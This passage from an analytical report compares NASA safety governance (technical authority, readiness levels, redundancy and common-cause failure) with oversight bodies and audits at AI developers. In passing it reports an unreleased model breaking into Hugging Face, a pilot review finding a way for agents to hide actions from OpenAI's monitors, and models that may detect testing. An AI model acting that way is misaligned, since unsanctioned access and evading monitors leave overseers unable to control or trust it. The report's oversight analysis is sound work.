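Dulac and colleagues also found a gap in the authority's independence. Warrant holders were protected from project budgets and schedules, but they got much of their information from "trusted agents", engineers who also worked on the projects. If a project overloaded or pressured those engineers, the warrant holder might never hear about a problem.

A related report, *Modeling, Analyzing, and Engineering NASA's Safety Culture* (Leveson, Barrett and colleagues, 2005), warned that new structures tend not to last if the organization's values and pressures stay the same. NASA's own history supported this, as the protections it introduced after Challenger had slowly weakened by the time of Columbia.

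### The revision and a disputed launch

Michael Griffin, who succeeded O'Keefe in 2005, replaced the warrant holders the following year. He moved technical authority into the engineering organizations at NASA's centers, where it ran from each project's chief engineer up to the center director and then to the administrator. Program managers reported to the administrator through a separate chain. Before a flight, the technical authority certified that the requirements were good enough for safe operation, the program manager certified that the program had met them, and the safety organization certified that the manager had complied.

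Training slides titled NASA's *Technical Authority* (2007) explain how the revised arrangement worked. Only people funded from outside the program could hold the authority. As an invented example, suppose NASA required a safety factor of 1.4 for a pressure tank, and a project chose 1.6 to be cautious. The project could return to 1.4 without asking, because it had added the extra margin itself. To use 1.3, it would need the technical authority's approval, and a refusal would be binding unless higher officials overturned it.

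The authority had less power over other decisions. If a technical authority formally objected to a program's plan, the manager could go ahead "at risk" while more senior officials considered the objection, as long as those officials knew beforehand. In extreme cases, NASA's safety chief could suspend any operation. The revision also allowed one person to serve as both a project's engineering authority and its systems engineering manager, with the project manager's agreement. NASA limited that person's power over waivers because people should not judge their own work, but the separation was weaker than the Columbia investigators had wanted.

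The readiness review for the shuttle Discovery in June 2006 was a public test of NASA's new openness to dissent. Near the end of the review, about 25 senior managers said whether they were "go" or "no go" for launch. The Sun Journal reported that all but two were "go". The exceptions were the chief engineer, Chris Scolese, and the safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, who worried that pieces of foam on the fuel tank called ice-frost ramps could break off and hit the shuttle. Harwood (2006) reported in *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* that Discovery would be the first shuttle to fly with a system that NASA had formally placed in its "unacceptable risk" category.

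Griffin decided to launch. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch* reports that the two dissenters thought the risk of losing the shuttle was too high. They went along with him because the crew could take shelter on the space station and wait for a rescue flight if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery launched on July 4 and landed safely.

This was an improvement over Columbia. The safety chief objected in front of the other managers and put his refusal in writing, and the public knew about it before the launch. But the senior technical officials could not make the program fix the ramps first. Discovery's safe return doesn't show that Griffin was right, since shuttles had survived foam strikes for 22 years. NASA has kept the system of technical authorities, and its *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018) describes them as a key part of the agency's checks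 and balances.

### Five parts of independence

NASA's experience suggests five things to look for in any body that checks a powerful organization:

- **Money.** The people under review should not control the reviewer's budget. The shuttle program could decide how much safety work to buy.
- **Technical staff.** The reviewer needs people who can do their own analysis. NASA's safety staff often had to accept the program's figures or argue with people who had more information.
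- **Access.** The reviewer should be able to get evidence without the project's permission. Columbia's engineers needed pictures, and the managers who had to approve them had already decided that the foam was harmless.
- **Control of waivers.** Someone outside the project should decide when it may depart from a requirement.
- **Power to stop.** The reviewer should be able to halt work, or at least make someone senior overrule it on the record.

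A body can be strong in one of these and weak in another. The table compares NASA's arrangements with four that apply, or would apply, to AI developers.

| Arrangement | Money | Technical staff | Access | Waivers | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia investigators' proposal | From headquarters | Its own | Owns the hazard reports | Sole power to grant | Verifies launch readiness |
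| NASA's revised authority | Separate from the program | Engineers at NASA's centers | Sits on program boards | Binding on its own requirements | Safety chief can suspend work |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | From OpenAI | Mainly the company's | Company reports and briefings | Can review leadership's decisions | Can halt a release |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees hold no stake | Outside reviewers on request | Regular briefings | No direct control | Indirect, by electing directors |
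| Frontier auditing proposal | Often from the company | Auditor's own | Deep, under confidentiality | None | None |
| White House accord | Company hires the auditor | Auditor's own | Left to the company | None | None |

### Oversight by a committee and a trust

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the clearest power to halt a model's release. The company made it an independent committee of its board in September 2024, with Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its business under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Those agreements confirmed that the committee could require safeguards and halt releases. Under them, the committee's chair could not sit on the for-profit company's board but could attend its meetings.

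The committee can rely on the agreements more than on a promise from OpenAI alone, because two public officials have an interest in whether OpenAI keeps to them. The committee is weaker on staff and access. Its members are part-time directors who learn about a model mainly through the company's reports and briefings, and company leadership appoints the internal advisory group that reviews the evidence first. The committee can stop a release if the reports are alarming, but it may not notice if they leave something out. At NASA, engineers emailed colleagues about the foam, but those emails never reached the managers running the mission.

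Most of the committee's known power also applies to releases, so it would not have covered the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face. By contrast, NASA's safety chief could suspend any operation, including work on the ground.

When Anthropic described its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, the trustees had no financial stake in the company and were due to gain the right to elect a majority of its board. That right could give them great influence over the company's direction, but electing directors is a slow way to deal with a particular model. If trustees disagreed with a release, the model would already be in use by the time they replaced any directors.

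According to Anthropic, version 3.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on April 29, 2026, gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly. Requiring the Trust's approval makes it harder for Anthropic to choose friendly reviewers, and trustees without technical training can rely on the reviewers' expertise.

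The Trust still has to know when to ask, and it relies mainly on briefings from the company it oversees. A reviewer who starts with a finished Risk Report comes in after the company has chosen the tests, run them and drafted the argument. This timing matters because the evidence now depends heavily on judgment. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for AI research, but acknowledged that ruling the threshold out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

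Anthropic sets its own requirements, and neither the Trust nor the reviewers control them. It issued versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 of its policy between April 2 and May 26, 2026, and the last revised a threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Some changes were clarifications, and a new policy needs frequent correction, but changing a threshold can have the same effect as granting a waiver. A NASA project would have needed approval from whoever set the requirement.

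The company has also tried to make it easier for staff to speak up. In March 2026 it posted revised rules on reporting violations of the policy, which added more channels and a way to ask informally about a possible violation. Such channels are worth having, but NASA had an anonymous safety reporting system before Columbia, and the investigators still found that dissent rarely reached the top.

### Outside auditors

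In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a more ambitious plan for outside review, in which independent experts would use confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, its protection against theft and how it makes safety decisions.

Developers currently grant outsiders access usually through individual contracts, and can influence what they examine, when they do it and what they publish. Under the proposal, auditors could interview staff and see a model's internal workings, its training records, and the company's computing use and governance records. A few members of the audit team might read especially sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

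The proposal grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine a particular system. At the second, which the proposal recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors get more confidential information and look more broadly at the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible, but at the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

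This grading would help investors or regulators see how much an audit relied on direct inspection and how much on information from the company. NASA made a similar distinction in the 1990s, when it moved much of its shuttle work from "oversight" to what it called "insight". It cut mandatory inspections by more than half and relied more on reviews and data from its contractor. Either arrangement could produce a favorable report, but NASA learned less about the hardware under the second.

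The scheme is weakest on auditors' financial independence. If a developer hires and pays its auditor, the auditor may worry about losing the next contract. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms to discourage companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people moving between auditors and developers. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and for an oversight body modeled on the one that supervises US accounting firms. These measures would make auditors less dependent on developers, but would not give them control of waivers or the power to stop a release. An audit could still lead to a release being stopped if a regulator, insurer or large customer acted on it.

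Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026. The deadline implements an accord that the companies signed with the White House in September. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies' new controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as happened in the Hugging Face breach.

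The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the companies' minimum internal standards. An auditor hired in December can examine a developer's existing framework but will have little to check on the new controls until the company has written its standards. The companies also write those standards themselves. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. By January 31, each company will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

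The accord still has some practical value because it puts auditors into companies that might otherwise have waited for a law to require them, and those auditors can start learning how the companies work. But if an auditor finds a serious problem, the company can decide what to do about it and whether to tell anyone else.

Illinois Senate Bill 315, signed in July 2026, requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to do so. The law is more binding than the accord because a developer can't drop the requirement when an audit becomes inconvenient. It also gives new auditing firms a reason to hire and train people, because they can expect steady work.

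Models improve so quickly that an annual audit could be out of date long before the next one. Brundage and colleagues suggest attaching conditions to each finding, so that it expires when the facts behind it change. They also suggest reviews after major releases or serious incidents, with automated monitoring in between.

### Whether outsiders know enough

Developers can reasonably object that outsiders know less about their models than the people who built them. Much of the relevant knowledge is confidential, experts are scarce, and methods change within months. A poorly informed reviewer may approve a dangerous model or delay a harmless one.

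NASA's record gives this objection some support. In 1996, an outside safety panel reviewed the agency's plan to hand most shuttle operations to a single contractor and concluded that the plan had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, another team found that cost-cutting was weakening the program's ability to manage risk. NASA had also lost much of its own expertise to the contractor. In the MIT group's simulation, contracting out more work had little effect on risk until NASA could no longer oversee the contractor, at which point risk rose sharply.

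The Aerospace Corporation shows that outsiders can know enough to review a system if they have permanent staff, laboratories and regular access. It follows a launch from early design requirements until after the flight, so it already knows the rocket well by the final week before launch. In AI, some comparable evidence comes from the pilot review in which METR and Redwood Research found a way for AI agents to hide actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI's own staff had either missed the weakness or not yet fixed it.

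The speed of releases is a harder problem. OpenAI released Astra two days after confirming that it was a Critical model. An auditor who started after that confirmation could have done little more than read the documents. For outside review to be useful, the company would have to give reviewers access during training and enough time to finish.

### Whether insiders can be independent

People inside a company know the model, but they also know that a delay could hurt their colleagues, their own careers and the value of their shares. They may have helped design the tests and so find it hard to believe that the tests are inadequate. The Columbia accident is strong evidence for this concern, since many of the people who stayed silent were safety staff.

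But insiders were also the first to notice the danger. Engineers at two NASA centers were worried about the foam within days and discussed what it might do to the shuttle on landing, but they had no way to make managers act. Three years later, Scolese and O'Connor refused to approve Discovery's launch. They were also NASA insiders, but they worked outside the shuttle program. An AI developer could create a similar separation by having the head of safety testing report to an independent board committee and giving that person a budget and staff that the people responsible for releases could not cut.

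This would not remove every conflict. Griffin was responsible for both the shuttle's schedule and its safety, and both chains of command led to him. At a company, they would lead to the chief executive or the board, whose members have a duty to look after the business. Even NASA, which had no shareholders, struggled to keep safety staff independent.

For that reason, outsiders would be most useful in decisions about waivers. Day-to-day testing needs people who know the model and can work at the developer's pace. Waivers come up less often and depend less on inside knowledge. They include decisions to move a threshold, accept weaker safeguards because of a rival, or treat an ambiguous result as a pass. The company could make the case for a waiver with evidence, and someone it does not employ could decide whether to grant it. Among AI developers' arrangements, OpenAI's committee comes closest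 to this, but it reviews the leadership's decisions and does not have to approve each exception beforehand.

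## Technology readiness levels for machine learning

Reviewers and project managers in aerospace and defense usually describe a new technology's maturity by its technology readiness level (TRL), a common scale that runs from 1, for a basic principle, to 9, for successful operation. According to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, NASA researcher Stan Sadin devised the first version in 1974. It had seven levels, which NASA formally defined in 1989 and expanded to nine in the 1990s.

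The scale spread to weapons buying after 1999. That year the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported that maturing a technology before putting it into a product was perhaps the most important factor in the product's success. The Pentagon then began requiring readiness ratings for major programs.

| Level | What the developers have shown |
|---|---|
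| 1 | Research supports the basic principles |
| 2 | The technology has a possible use, though it is still speculative |
| 3 | Experiments support the most important predictions |
| 4 | The basic components work together in a laboratory |
| 5 | The components work together in a relevant environment |
| 6 | A prototype works in a relevant environment |
| 7 | A prototype works in an operational environment |
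| 8 | The finished system passes its tests |
| 9 | The system has worked on real missions |

### From the laboratory to real use

The hardest judgments come between levels 4 and 7. Suppose engineers are developing a pump to cool a satellite's instruments. At level 4, a rough version pumps fluid on a laboratory bench. Levels 5 and 6 require testing in a relevant environment, which reproduces the conditions of real use that could make the technology fail. For the pump, these conditions include the vibration of launch, a vacuum, and repeated heating and cooling. By level 6, the engineers are testing a prototype close to the final size, weight and performance. Level 7 requires testing in the operational environment, which for this pump is space.

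GAO's *TRA Guide*, a 2020 manual on technology readiness assessments, recommends reaching level 7 before building a technology into a system. It accepts level 6 for spacecraft because testing each part in space first would be impractical. Assessors should see records of who ran the tests, what went wrong, and how the test conditions differed from real use. A group of technologies gets the lowest rating among its members, so a group with nine parts at level 8 and one at level 3 is rated level 3.

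A readiness rating applies only to the environment in which the technology qualified for it. NASA lost the Mars Observer spacecraft in 1993, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. Its designers had reused equipment from Earth-orbiting satellites, which normally pressurize their fuel tanks soon after launch. Mars Observer's tanks were due to be pressurized 11 months after launch, and investigators thought propellant had probably leaked through valves during the long flight and caused a rupture.

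### What immature technology costs

The best-known evidence for readiness levels comes from GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006), which compared weapons programs that started development with mature technologies (level 7 for most systems) with programs that did not. Development costs rose by an average of 4.8 percent over the first full estimate in the mature group and 34.9 percent in the immature group.

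The Pentagon objected that its policy required only a demonstration in a relevant environment (level 6). By that standard, costs rose 18.8 percent in the mature group and 34.6 percent in the immature group. Moving from realistic tests to real use was therefore associated with much lower cost growth.

The comparison has serious limits. Only 10 percent of the 30 programs with available data had started with fully mature technologies, so the 4.8 percent average probably comes from about three programs. Program offices supplied the ratings, and GAO did not check most of them. GAO also did not separate the effect of immature technology from other causes. For example, a program to improve an existing radar is more likely to start with mature technology than a program to shoot down missiles with an airborne laser, but it is also easier to keep on budget for other reasons. GAO found a similar gap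 the following year, 2.6 percent against 32.3 percent, but its annual reviews cover many of the same programs.

GAO measured cost rather than accidents, so its figures are evidence that readiness levels help managers plan. They are only indirect evidence about safety, since a program that is late and over budget may face more pressure to cut tests.

The Pentagon has often started developing weapons before their technology was mature. Before a major weapons program enters full development, US law requires the official in charge to certify, after an independent review, that its technology has worked in a relevant environment. But officials can influence the result by choosing which technologies to assess. GAO found that the Navy had understated the risks of its $126 billion Columbia-class submarine program by leaving several technologies off its list of critical technologies. In 2026, GAO reported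 that almost half the programs on one of the Pentagon's fast-track routes had started with immature technologies.

### A version for machine learning

Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021) adapted the scale to software that learns from data in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*. Nature Communications published their framework in 2022. The group included people from NASA and several technology companies, and drew explicitly on spacecraft engineering. They considered NASA's full process "overkill" for most machine learning and wanted something leaner.

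| Level | What the team does | What the review examines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Works out ideas and mathematics | Whether the ideas are valid and worth pursuing |
| 1 | Runs small experiments on sample data | Scientific rigor |
| 2 | Tests the principle in simulated conditions | Whether the results support the research claims |
| 3 | Writes a well-organized prototype | Software practices and version control |
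| 4 | Tries the technology on real data | Usefulness, data quality, privacy and security |
| 5 | Turns the model into a capability others can use | Completed research tests and agreed product requirements |
| 6 | Writes product-quality code for particular uses | Code, legal compliance and ethics |
| 7 | Connects it to existing systems | Data pipelines and tests |
| 8, "flight-ready" | Tests the final form | Every requirement, followed by a go/no-go decision |
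| 9 | Deploys and monitors it | Whether any part should go back a level |

At each review, the team presents its work together with the requirements and the tests that check them. The reviewers either approve the technology for the next level or list the remaining work. Only the head of the research team reviews level 0, engineers join the panel at level 3, and by level 8 the panel represents everyone with a stake in the product. Every review also includes an ethics checklist.

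A document called a TRL Card accompanies the technology from level to level. It lists the owners, reviewers, data, intended use and known weaknesses. An example card for a system that examines brain tissue, which was at level 4, states that the whole model will need retraining if the images come from a different source. It also states that a human expert must take part and that nobody has validated the system for other diseases. The card gives a model's users information that often stays with the people who trained it.

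Projects can also move down the scale, through what the framework calls switchbacks. A team may discover a gap and return a component to an earlier stage, or reviewers may send it back. After any change to a component already in service, the work must return to level 7 or lower. The component loses its rating and has to pass the later reviews again, which makes a switchback stricter than training the model on more data.

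Lavin and colleagues kept NASA's gradual move toward realistic tests, its reviews and its rule that a system is only as mature as its weakest part. But in their framework, a machine learning product enters level 9, the top level, when its owner deploys it, whereas NASA requires a system to have already succeeded on real missions. The framework's reviewers come mostly from inside the organization, and it has no equivalent of the independent review that US law requires for major weapons.

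### Finding meteors

One of the projects in the paper automated a search for meteors. Since 2010, a NASA project called CAMS had used hundreds of ordinary security cameras to film the night sky. Scientists collected hard disks from the cameras and checked each streak of light by hand. In 2017, a team at the Frontier Development Lab, an AI research program for space agencies, set out to train a model to check the streaks.

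At level 1, the team studied how meteors looked compared with planes, satellites, clouds and the eyes of cats looking into the cameras. At levels 2 and 3, it built a rough version of the whole system, from video to classification, so that reviewers could comment on a working system. At level 4, it trained models on real footage. Reviewers at that level, who included scientists and product managers as well as engineers, pressed the team to compare its results with existing methods and to deal with the shortage of meteor examples relative to other examples.

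At level 5, the team created a website where anyone could see the previous night's meteors and check the model's classifications. At level 6, feedback from the site led to a better training technique and features such as constellations and a zoom. Level 7 was difficult because the new software had to work with a camera system that other organizations had started building years earlier.

At level 8, the team tried a method for learning from a decade of unlabeled footage. The method raised test scores slightly, but the team sent it back to level 7 for the next version to avoid delaying the release. The deployed system still needs monitoring because smoke, unusual clouds, and fireflies near the cameras in Australia and New Zealand can cause errors. It can pass uncertain cases to scientists. The camera network has grown sixfold and detected ten previously unknown meteor showers.

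### Does it work, and who uses it?

The meteor project succeeded, but it might have succeeded without the framework. Lavin and colleagues often write that a team would probably have missed a problem without the framework's reviews. They do not compare their projects with similar ones run differently, or measure how many failures or delays the reviews prevented. The framework was first published at a 2020 workshop, three years after the meteor project began, so the account of the project's early stages may be partly a reconstruction.

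They have better evidence that machine learning needs more discipline. A review they cite started from more than 2,000 studies of machine learning for COVID-19 and found no model fit for clinical use, because of flawed methods or bias. GAO's analysis had limits, but it did compare programs that had mature technology with programs that didn't. A software company could make a similar comparison by recording the level at which each project entered product development and how often the product later failed.

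The clearest later use of the framework is as a basis for other scales. *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026) merges it with two other frameworks into a nine-level scale, partly because the original requires access to a developer's internal records. The RAIL software assigns a level from a written description of the work, and weaknesses in areas such as the specification or data quality can cap the rating. The software would let an investor or a government agency compare many projects quickly, but the rating depends on what the developer chose to write, whereas GAO wants assessors to examine test records and interview the people who ran the tests.

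*Prompt Readiness Levels (PRL)* (2026) applies nine levels to prompts, the written instructions people give a model. The early levels cover the prompt's purpose, the middle ones its reliability and security, and the highest its record in use. But a prompt's results depend on the model, so a company that switches models would have to retest even a top-rated prompt.

The safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate models by capability level rather than technology readiness level. Both scales ascend, but a higher capability level calls for a different response than a higher readiness level.

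### Ready and dangerous

A high readiness level is a reason to go ahead with a technology, while a high capability level is a reason to add protection first. The meteor detector is highly ready and almost harmless, but a new frontier model could be dangerous in the hands of an attacker and still too unreliable for ordinary work.

Suppose a model can break into a certain kind of computer system in one attempt out of ten. Engineers would give it a low readiness level for this task because it usually fails. But an attacker who can make 30 independent attempts has about a 96 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9³⁰), so a safety team might already have to treat the model as dangerous.

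Missing evidence also affects the two scales differently. Engineers who skip a test of a pump cannot claim the next readiness level, so the program has to wait. But if an AI developer skips or skimps on a test of a model's hacking ability, the model may get a lower capability level and the developer may release it sooner. A developer that borrowed the readiness scale's numbers without its burden of proof would lose what makes the scale cautious.

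A readiness assessment cannot replace a risk assessment. GAO states that its readiness assessments do not assign a risk level to a project. Lavin's framework includes a risk score, which multiplies the probability that a component will fail by the component's value on a scale of 1 to 10. This score may help a product team decide what to test first, but it counts the worst possible failure as only ten times as bad as the most trivial. A 1 percent chance of a disaster therefore gets the same score as a 10 percent chance of a minor annoyance.

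### The environment of a general-purpose model

Engineers can choose a relevant environment for the satellite pump because they know where it will go and what it will do there, but a frontier model has no such fixed job. In the US Department of Transportation's version of the scale, which GAO reprints, one criterion for level 6 is that the users, physical surroundings and input data are fully known. They are not fully known for a general-purpose model, so by that criterion it could not reach level 6 even after years on sale.

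It makes sense to rate each use of a model separately, since the same model might be at level 9 for summarizing meeting notes and level 4 for managing a chemical plant. This follows the rule that would have helped Mars Observer and fits Lavin's framework, which requires teams to test on real data from the intended application.

A developer can then ask which conditions could cause a failure in a particular use. For an agent that reads a company's email and pays its bills, the relevant environment would include forged invoices, instructions hidden in messages by criminals, and requests that even a human clerk would find ambiguous. A test with a few hundred genuine invoices would be only a laboratory test, however well the agent did. Because some models may detect that they are being tested, the developer would also need evidence that behavior in the test carries over to real work.

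Rating each use separately is difficult because a developer that sells access to a model cannot assess every customer's application, and many customers lack the skill to do it themselves. The developer could publish ratings for common uses and restrict uses with potentially severe consequences until someone has tested them. Ratings can help prevent accidents, but they don't replace protection against misuse, because a person planning a crime will ignore the ratings.

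### When retraining changes the system

NASA treats a major improvement as a new technology. In its example, the shuttle's fuel cells were at level 9, but an engineer's idea for greatly improving them would start at level 1, while the old design kept its rating. This rule is easy to apply when a change affects one part, but retraining a neural network can alter all the numbers that determine its behavior, which can change behavior the developer did not intend to change.

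Lavin's required return to level 7 is a reasonable minimum for a narrow system. The team runs each new version on a fixed set of test data and can see whether the meteor detector has started to miss meteors. A fixed test is less reassuring for a frontier model because nobody can list everything that might have changed. For example, the persistence that worried OpenAI in GPT-6.1 Astra might not show up in a test that only scored correct answers.

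It helps to rate the training method separately from the model. If a company has used a method successfully many times, that is good evidence that the next run will produce a working model, but much weaker evidence that the new model will match the last one's safety record. An engine factory has an easier task because its engines are almost identical, and a short acceptance test can catch the defective ones.

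Models also change too quickly to build much of a track record. Chevrons, the saw-toothed edges that make some jet engines quieter, took about seven years to go from concept to commercial aircraft, progress that a NASA manager described as "almost meteoric." OpenAI was already deciding whether to release the next version of Astra in the month it released the first.

### Rating the safeguards

Readiness levels might be more useful for safeguards than for the models themselves. The question for safeguards is whether they work well enough to rely on, which is what readiness levels have traditionally assessed. But few proposals from 2025 or 2026 apply readiness levels this way, and there is no established scale for the readiness of safeguards or alignment methods.

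*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) proposes a way to assess the readiness of military AI. A system is fully ready only if its goals match the commander's intent, testing justifies confidence in it, and it has adequate oversight, sound data and prepared operators. A poor result on alignment could stop deployment, although commanders with an urgent need might knowingly accept a partial shortfall in some areas. The assessment rates the finished system, so a developer could use it to record that a system seems aligned without establishing whether the method that aligned it would work on the next one.

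A scale for safeguards could adapt the tests for the existing levels. For a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons, level 4 might require it to stop a fixed list of harmful questions. Level 6 would require a near-final version to withstand repeated attempts by skilled people who know how it works, without obstructing legitimate biologists. GAO already counts the type of adversary and the methods of attack as part of the environment for information technology. Level 7 would require a trial with real customers. Level 9 would be hard to establish because successful attackers have good reason not to reveal their success, and the rating would have to fall if attackers found a new technique.

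Developers could then adopt a rule like the one for major weapons programs and wait until the necessary safeguards had reached level 6 before training a model expected to cross a capability threshold. With such ratings, Anthropic could have seen early on that some of the protections its 2023 pause commitment depended on were still far from practical use.

The rule would work better for filters and security than for alignment. A developer can test a filter on today's models before training a stronger one. To test an alignment method in a relevant environment, the developer may need a model about as capable as the one it plans to build, and training that model is the step the rule is meant to control. Engineers can reproduce the vacuum of space in a ground chamber, but nobody has a comparable way to reproduce the behavior of a more capable model. A developer could increase capability in small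 steps and retest the method at each one, as OpenAI planned to do with smaller training runs before its largest. The method would then have been tested only on slightly weaker models, which would put it closer to level 5 than to level 7.

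## Redundancy and defense in depth

A safeguard does not have to be perfect if something else can catch what it misses. This is why crewed spacecraft carry spare computers and valves, and why AI developers put several protections around one model. The extra protection helps more when the safeguards fail for different reasons.

### Failure tolerance in crewed spaceflight

A spacecraft is failure tolerant if its equipment can fail without killing the crew. NASA's human-rating requirements, the rules for spacecraft that carry people, specify how many failures a vehicle must tolerate. The 1998 version required vehicles to tolerate two failures where practical and one otherwise, and the 2003 and 2005 versions called for two. The 2003 version also barred designers from counting emergency equipment, such as fire suppression and escape systems, toward the total. In 2008, NASA reduced the minimum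 to one failure and told designers to use a safety analysis to decide where they needed more. NASA (2023) kept that minimum in its current standard.

Because a spacecraft cannot carry a spare hull, NASA lets engineers address structural failure and burst pressure vessels with methods other than redundancy, such as safety margins, if its technical authorities accept them.

### The Shuttle's fifth computer

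The Space Shuttle's computers turned the pilots' hand movements into commands for the engines and control surfaces. Losing every computer during launch or landing would have destroyed the shuttle, so it carried five identical ones. In those phases, four of them ran the same software on the same data and compared results. If one failed, the other three could outvote it and the mission could continue. After a second failure, the shuttle could still land safely.

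This protected the crew against a broken chip, but a programming error would have made all four computers produce the same wrong answer, and the vote would not have caught it. NASA had not originally planned a backup for this case. According to NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics System*, engineers reconsidered because they worried about such errors and about the complexity of four tightly synchronized machines.

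NASA had already included the fifth computer in the design, mainly because nobody knew how much computing the shuttle would eventually need, and meant it to handle less essential tasks. NASA later used it to run the backup flight software, which a different company wrote, according to a description of the shuttle quoted in Johnson's *Space Shuttle General Purpose Computer (GPC) Case Study*. The backup monitored the four primary computers to keep track of the vehicle's state, and an astronaut could put it in control by pressing a button, though no crew ever had to.

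*An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (National Academies, 1993) described the Shuttle's two software systems as "essentially independent". But both teams used the same programming language, and their software ran on the same type of computer, so a hardware design flaw could still have affected all five computers.

The backup also created a new way for things to go wrong. On April 10, 1981, about 20 minutes before the shuttle's first scheduled launch, the crew and technicians could not start the backup software while the primary software was running. A timing error when the primary computers started up had left the two systems out of step, which Jack Garman of NASA later explained made starting the backup impossible. The shuttle flew two days later.

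### Copies, designs and barriers

Redundancy means having several copies of something that does one job, such as the shuttle's four primary computers. Diversity means doing the same job with a different design, as the shuttle's separately written backup software does. Defense in depth uses barriers that do different jobs. To protect a crew from a cabin fire, for example, engineers choose materials that do not burn easily, install smoke detectors and extinguishers, and provide breathing masks.

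Redundancy works best against random wear. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that physical parts often wear out independently, but that the same can't be assumed of design faults in software. Redundant components can also fail together because of their surroundings. Each joint in Challenger's boosters had two O-rings so that one could hold if the other failed, but both were made of the same rubber and both were cold on the morning of the launch.

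Different barriers can share a weakness too. If smoke detectors and extinguishers depend on the same power supply, a single electrical fault can disable both and perhaps start a fire.

### The common-cause calculation

Suppose a developer has three safeguards that each miss 1 dangerous request in 100. If the misses are independent, the chance that all three miss the same request is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in a million.

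Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's misses come from one cause that defeats all three, such as a kind of request that none of their designers thought of. That cause alone defeats all three in 0.1 × 0.01 of cases, or 1 in 1,000. The three together therefore fail a thousand times as often as multiplying their miss rates suggests, even though each one's own miss rate is unchanged.

Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model of common-cause failure, which is the failure of supposedly separate protections for one shared reason. Beta is the share of failures that have the common cause. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, defines it from the point of view of a single failure, as the chance that a common cause takes out the other channels too. For n layers that each miss a fraction p of cases:

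chance that all layers miss = beta × p + ((1 − beta) × p)ⁿ

In the example, the shared part is 0.001 and the independent part is 0.009³, or about 0.0000007. Nearly all the remaining risk therefore comes from the common cause, and adding layers hardly reduces it:

| Share of misses with a common cause (beta) | Two layers | Three layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
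| 1 percent | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 percent | 1 in 925 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 percent | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

With a beta of 10 percent, a developer gains almost nothing from a third layer, but halving beta would halve the risk.

Redundant aircraft systems have failed from a common cause even when their hardware was separate. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart and disabled all three hydraulic systems that moved the control surfaces. The crew steered with the remaining engines and reached an airport, but 112 people died in the crash landing.

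Engineers can estimate beta for pumps and valves from records of past failures. AI developers have few such records, and testing cannot easily replace them because experiments cannot justify assuming independence when failures are extremely rare, as Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

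In the 1970s and 1980s, some computer scientists hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately. The versions would run side by side and vote, a method called N-version programming. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310. The expected benefit depended on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

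The researchers gave 27 students at two universities the same specification and told them not to discuss it with each other. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 versions on a million more tests and compared the results with a carefully checked reference program.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst gave the right results more than 99 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when their individual failure rates implied only about 126 such tests if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

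The students made some of the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Many joint failures involved programs from both universities, so taking the same class could not explain them.

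Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA computer scientist who had helped propose N-version programming, and three of his former students attacked the experiment. They argued that it measured a casual process with classroom programmers, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In a UCLA experiment with six programs, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted.

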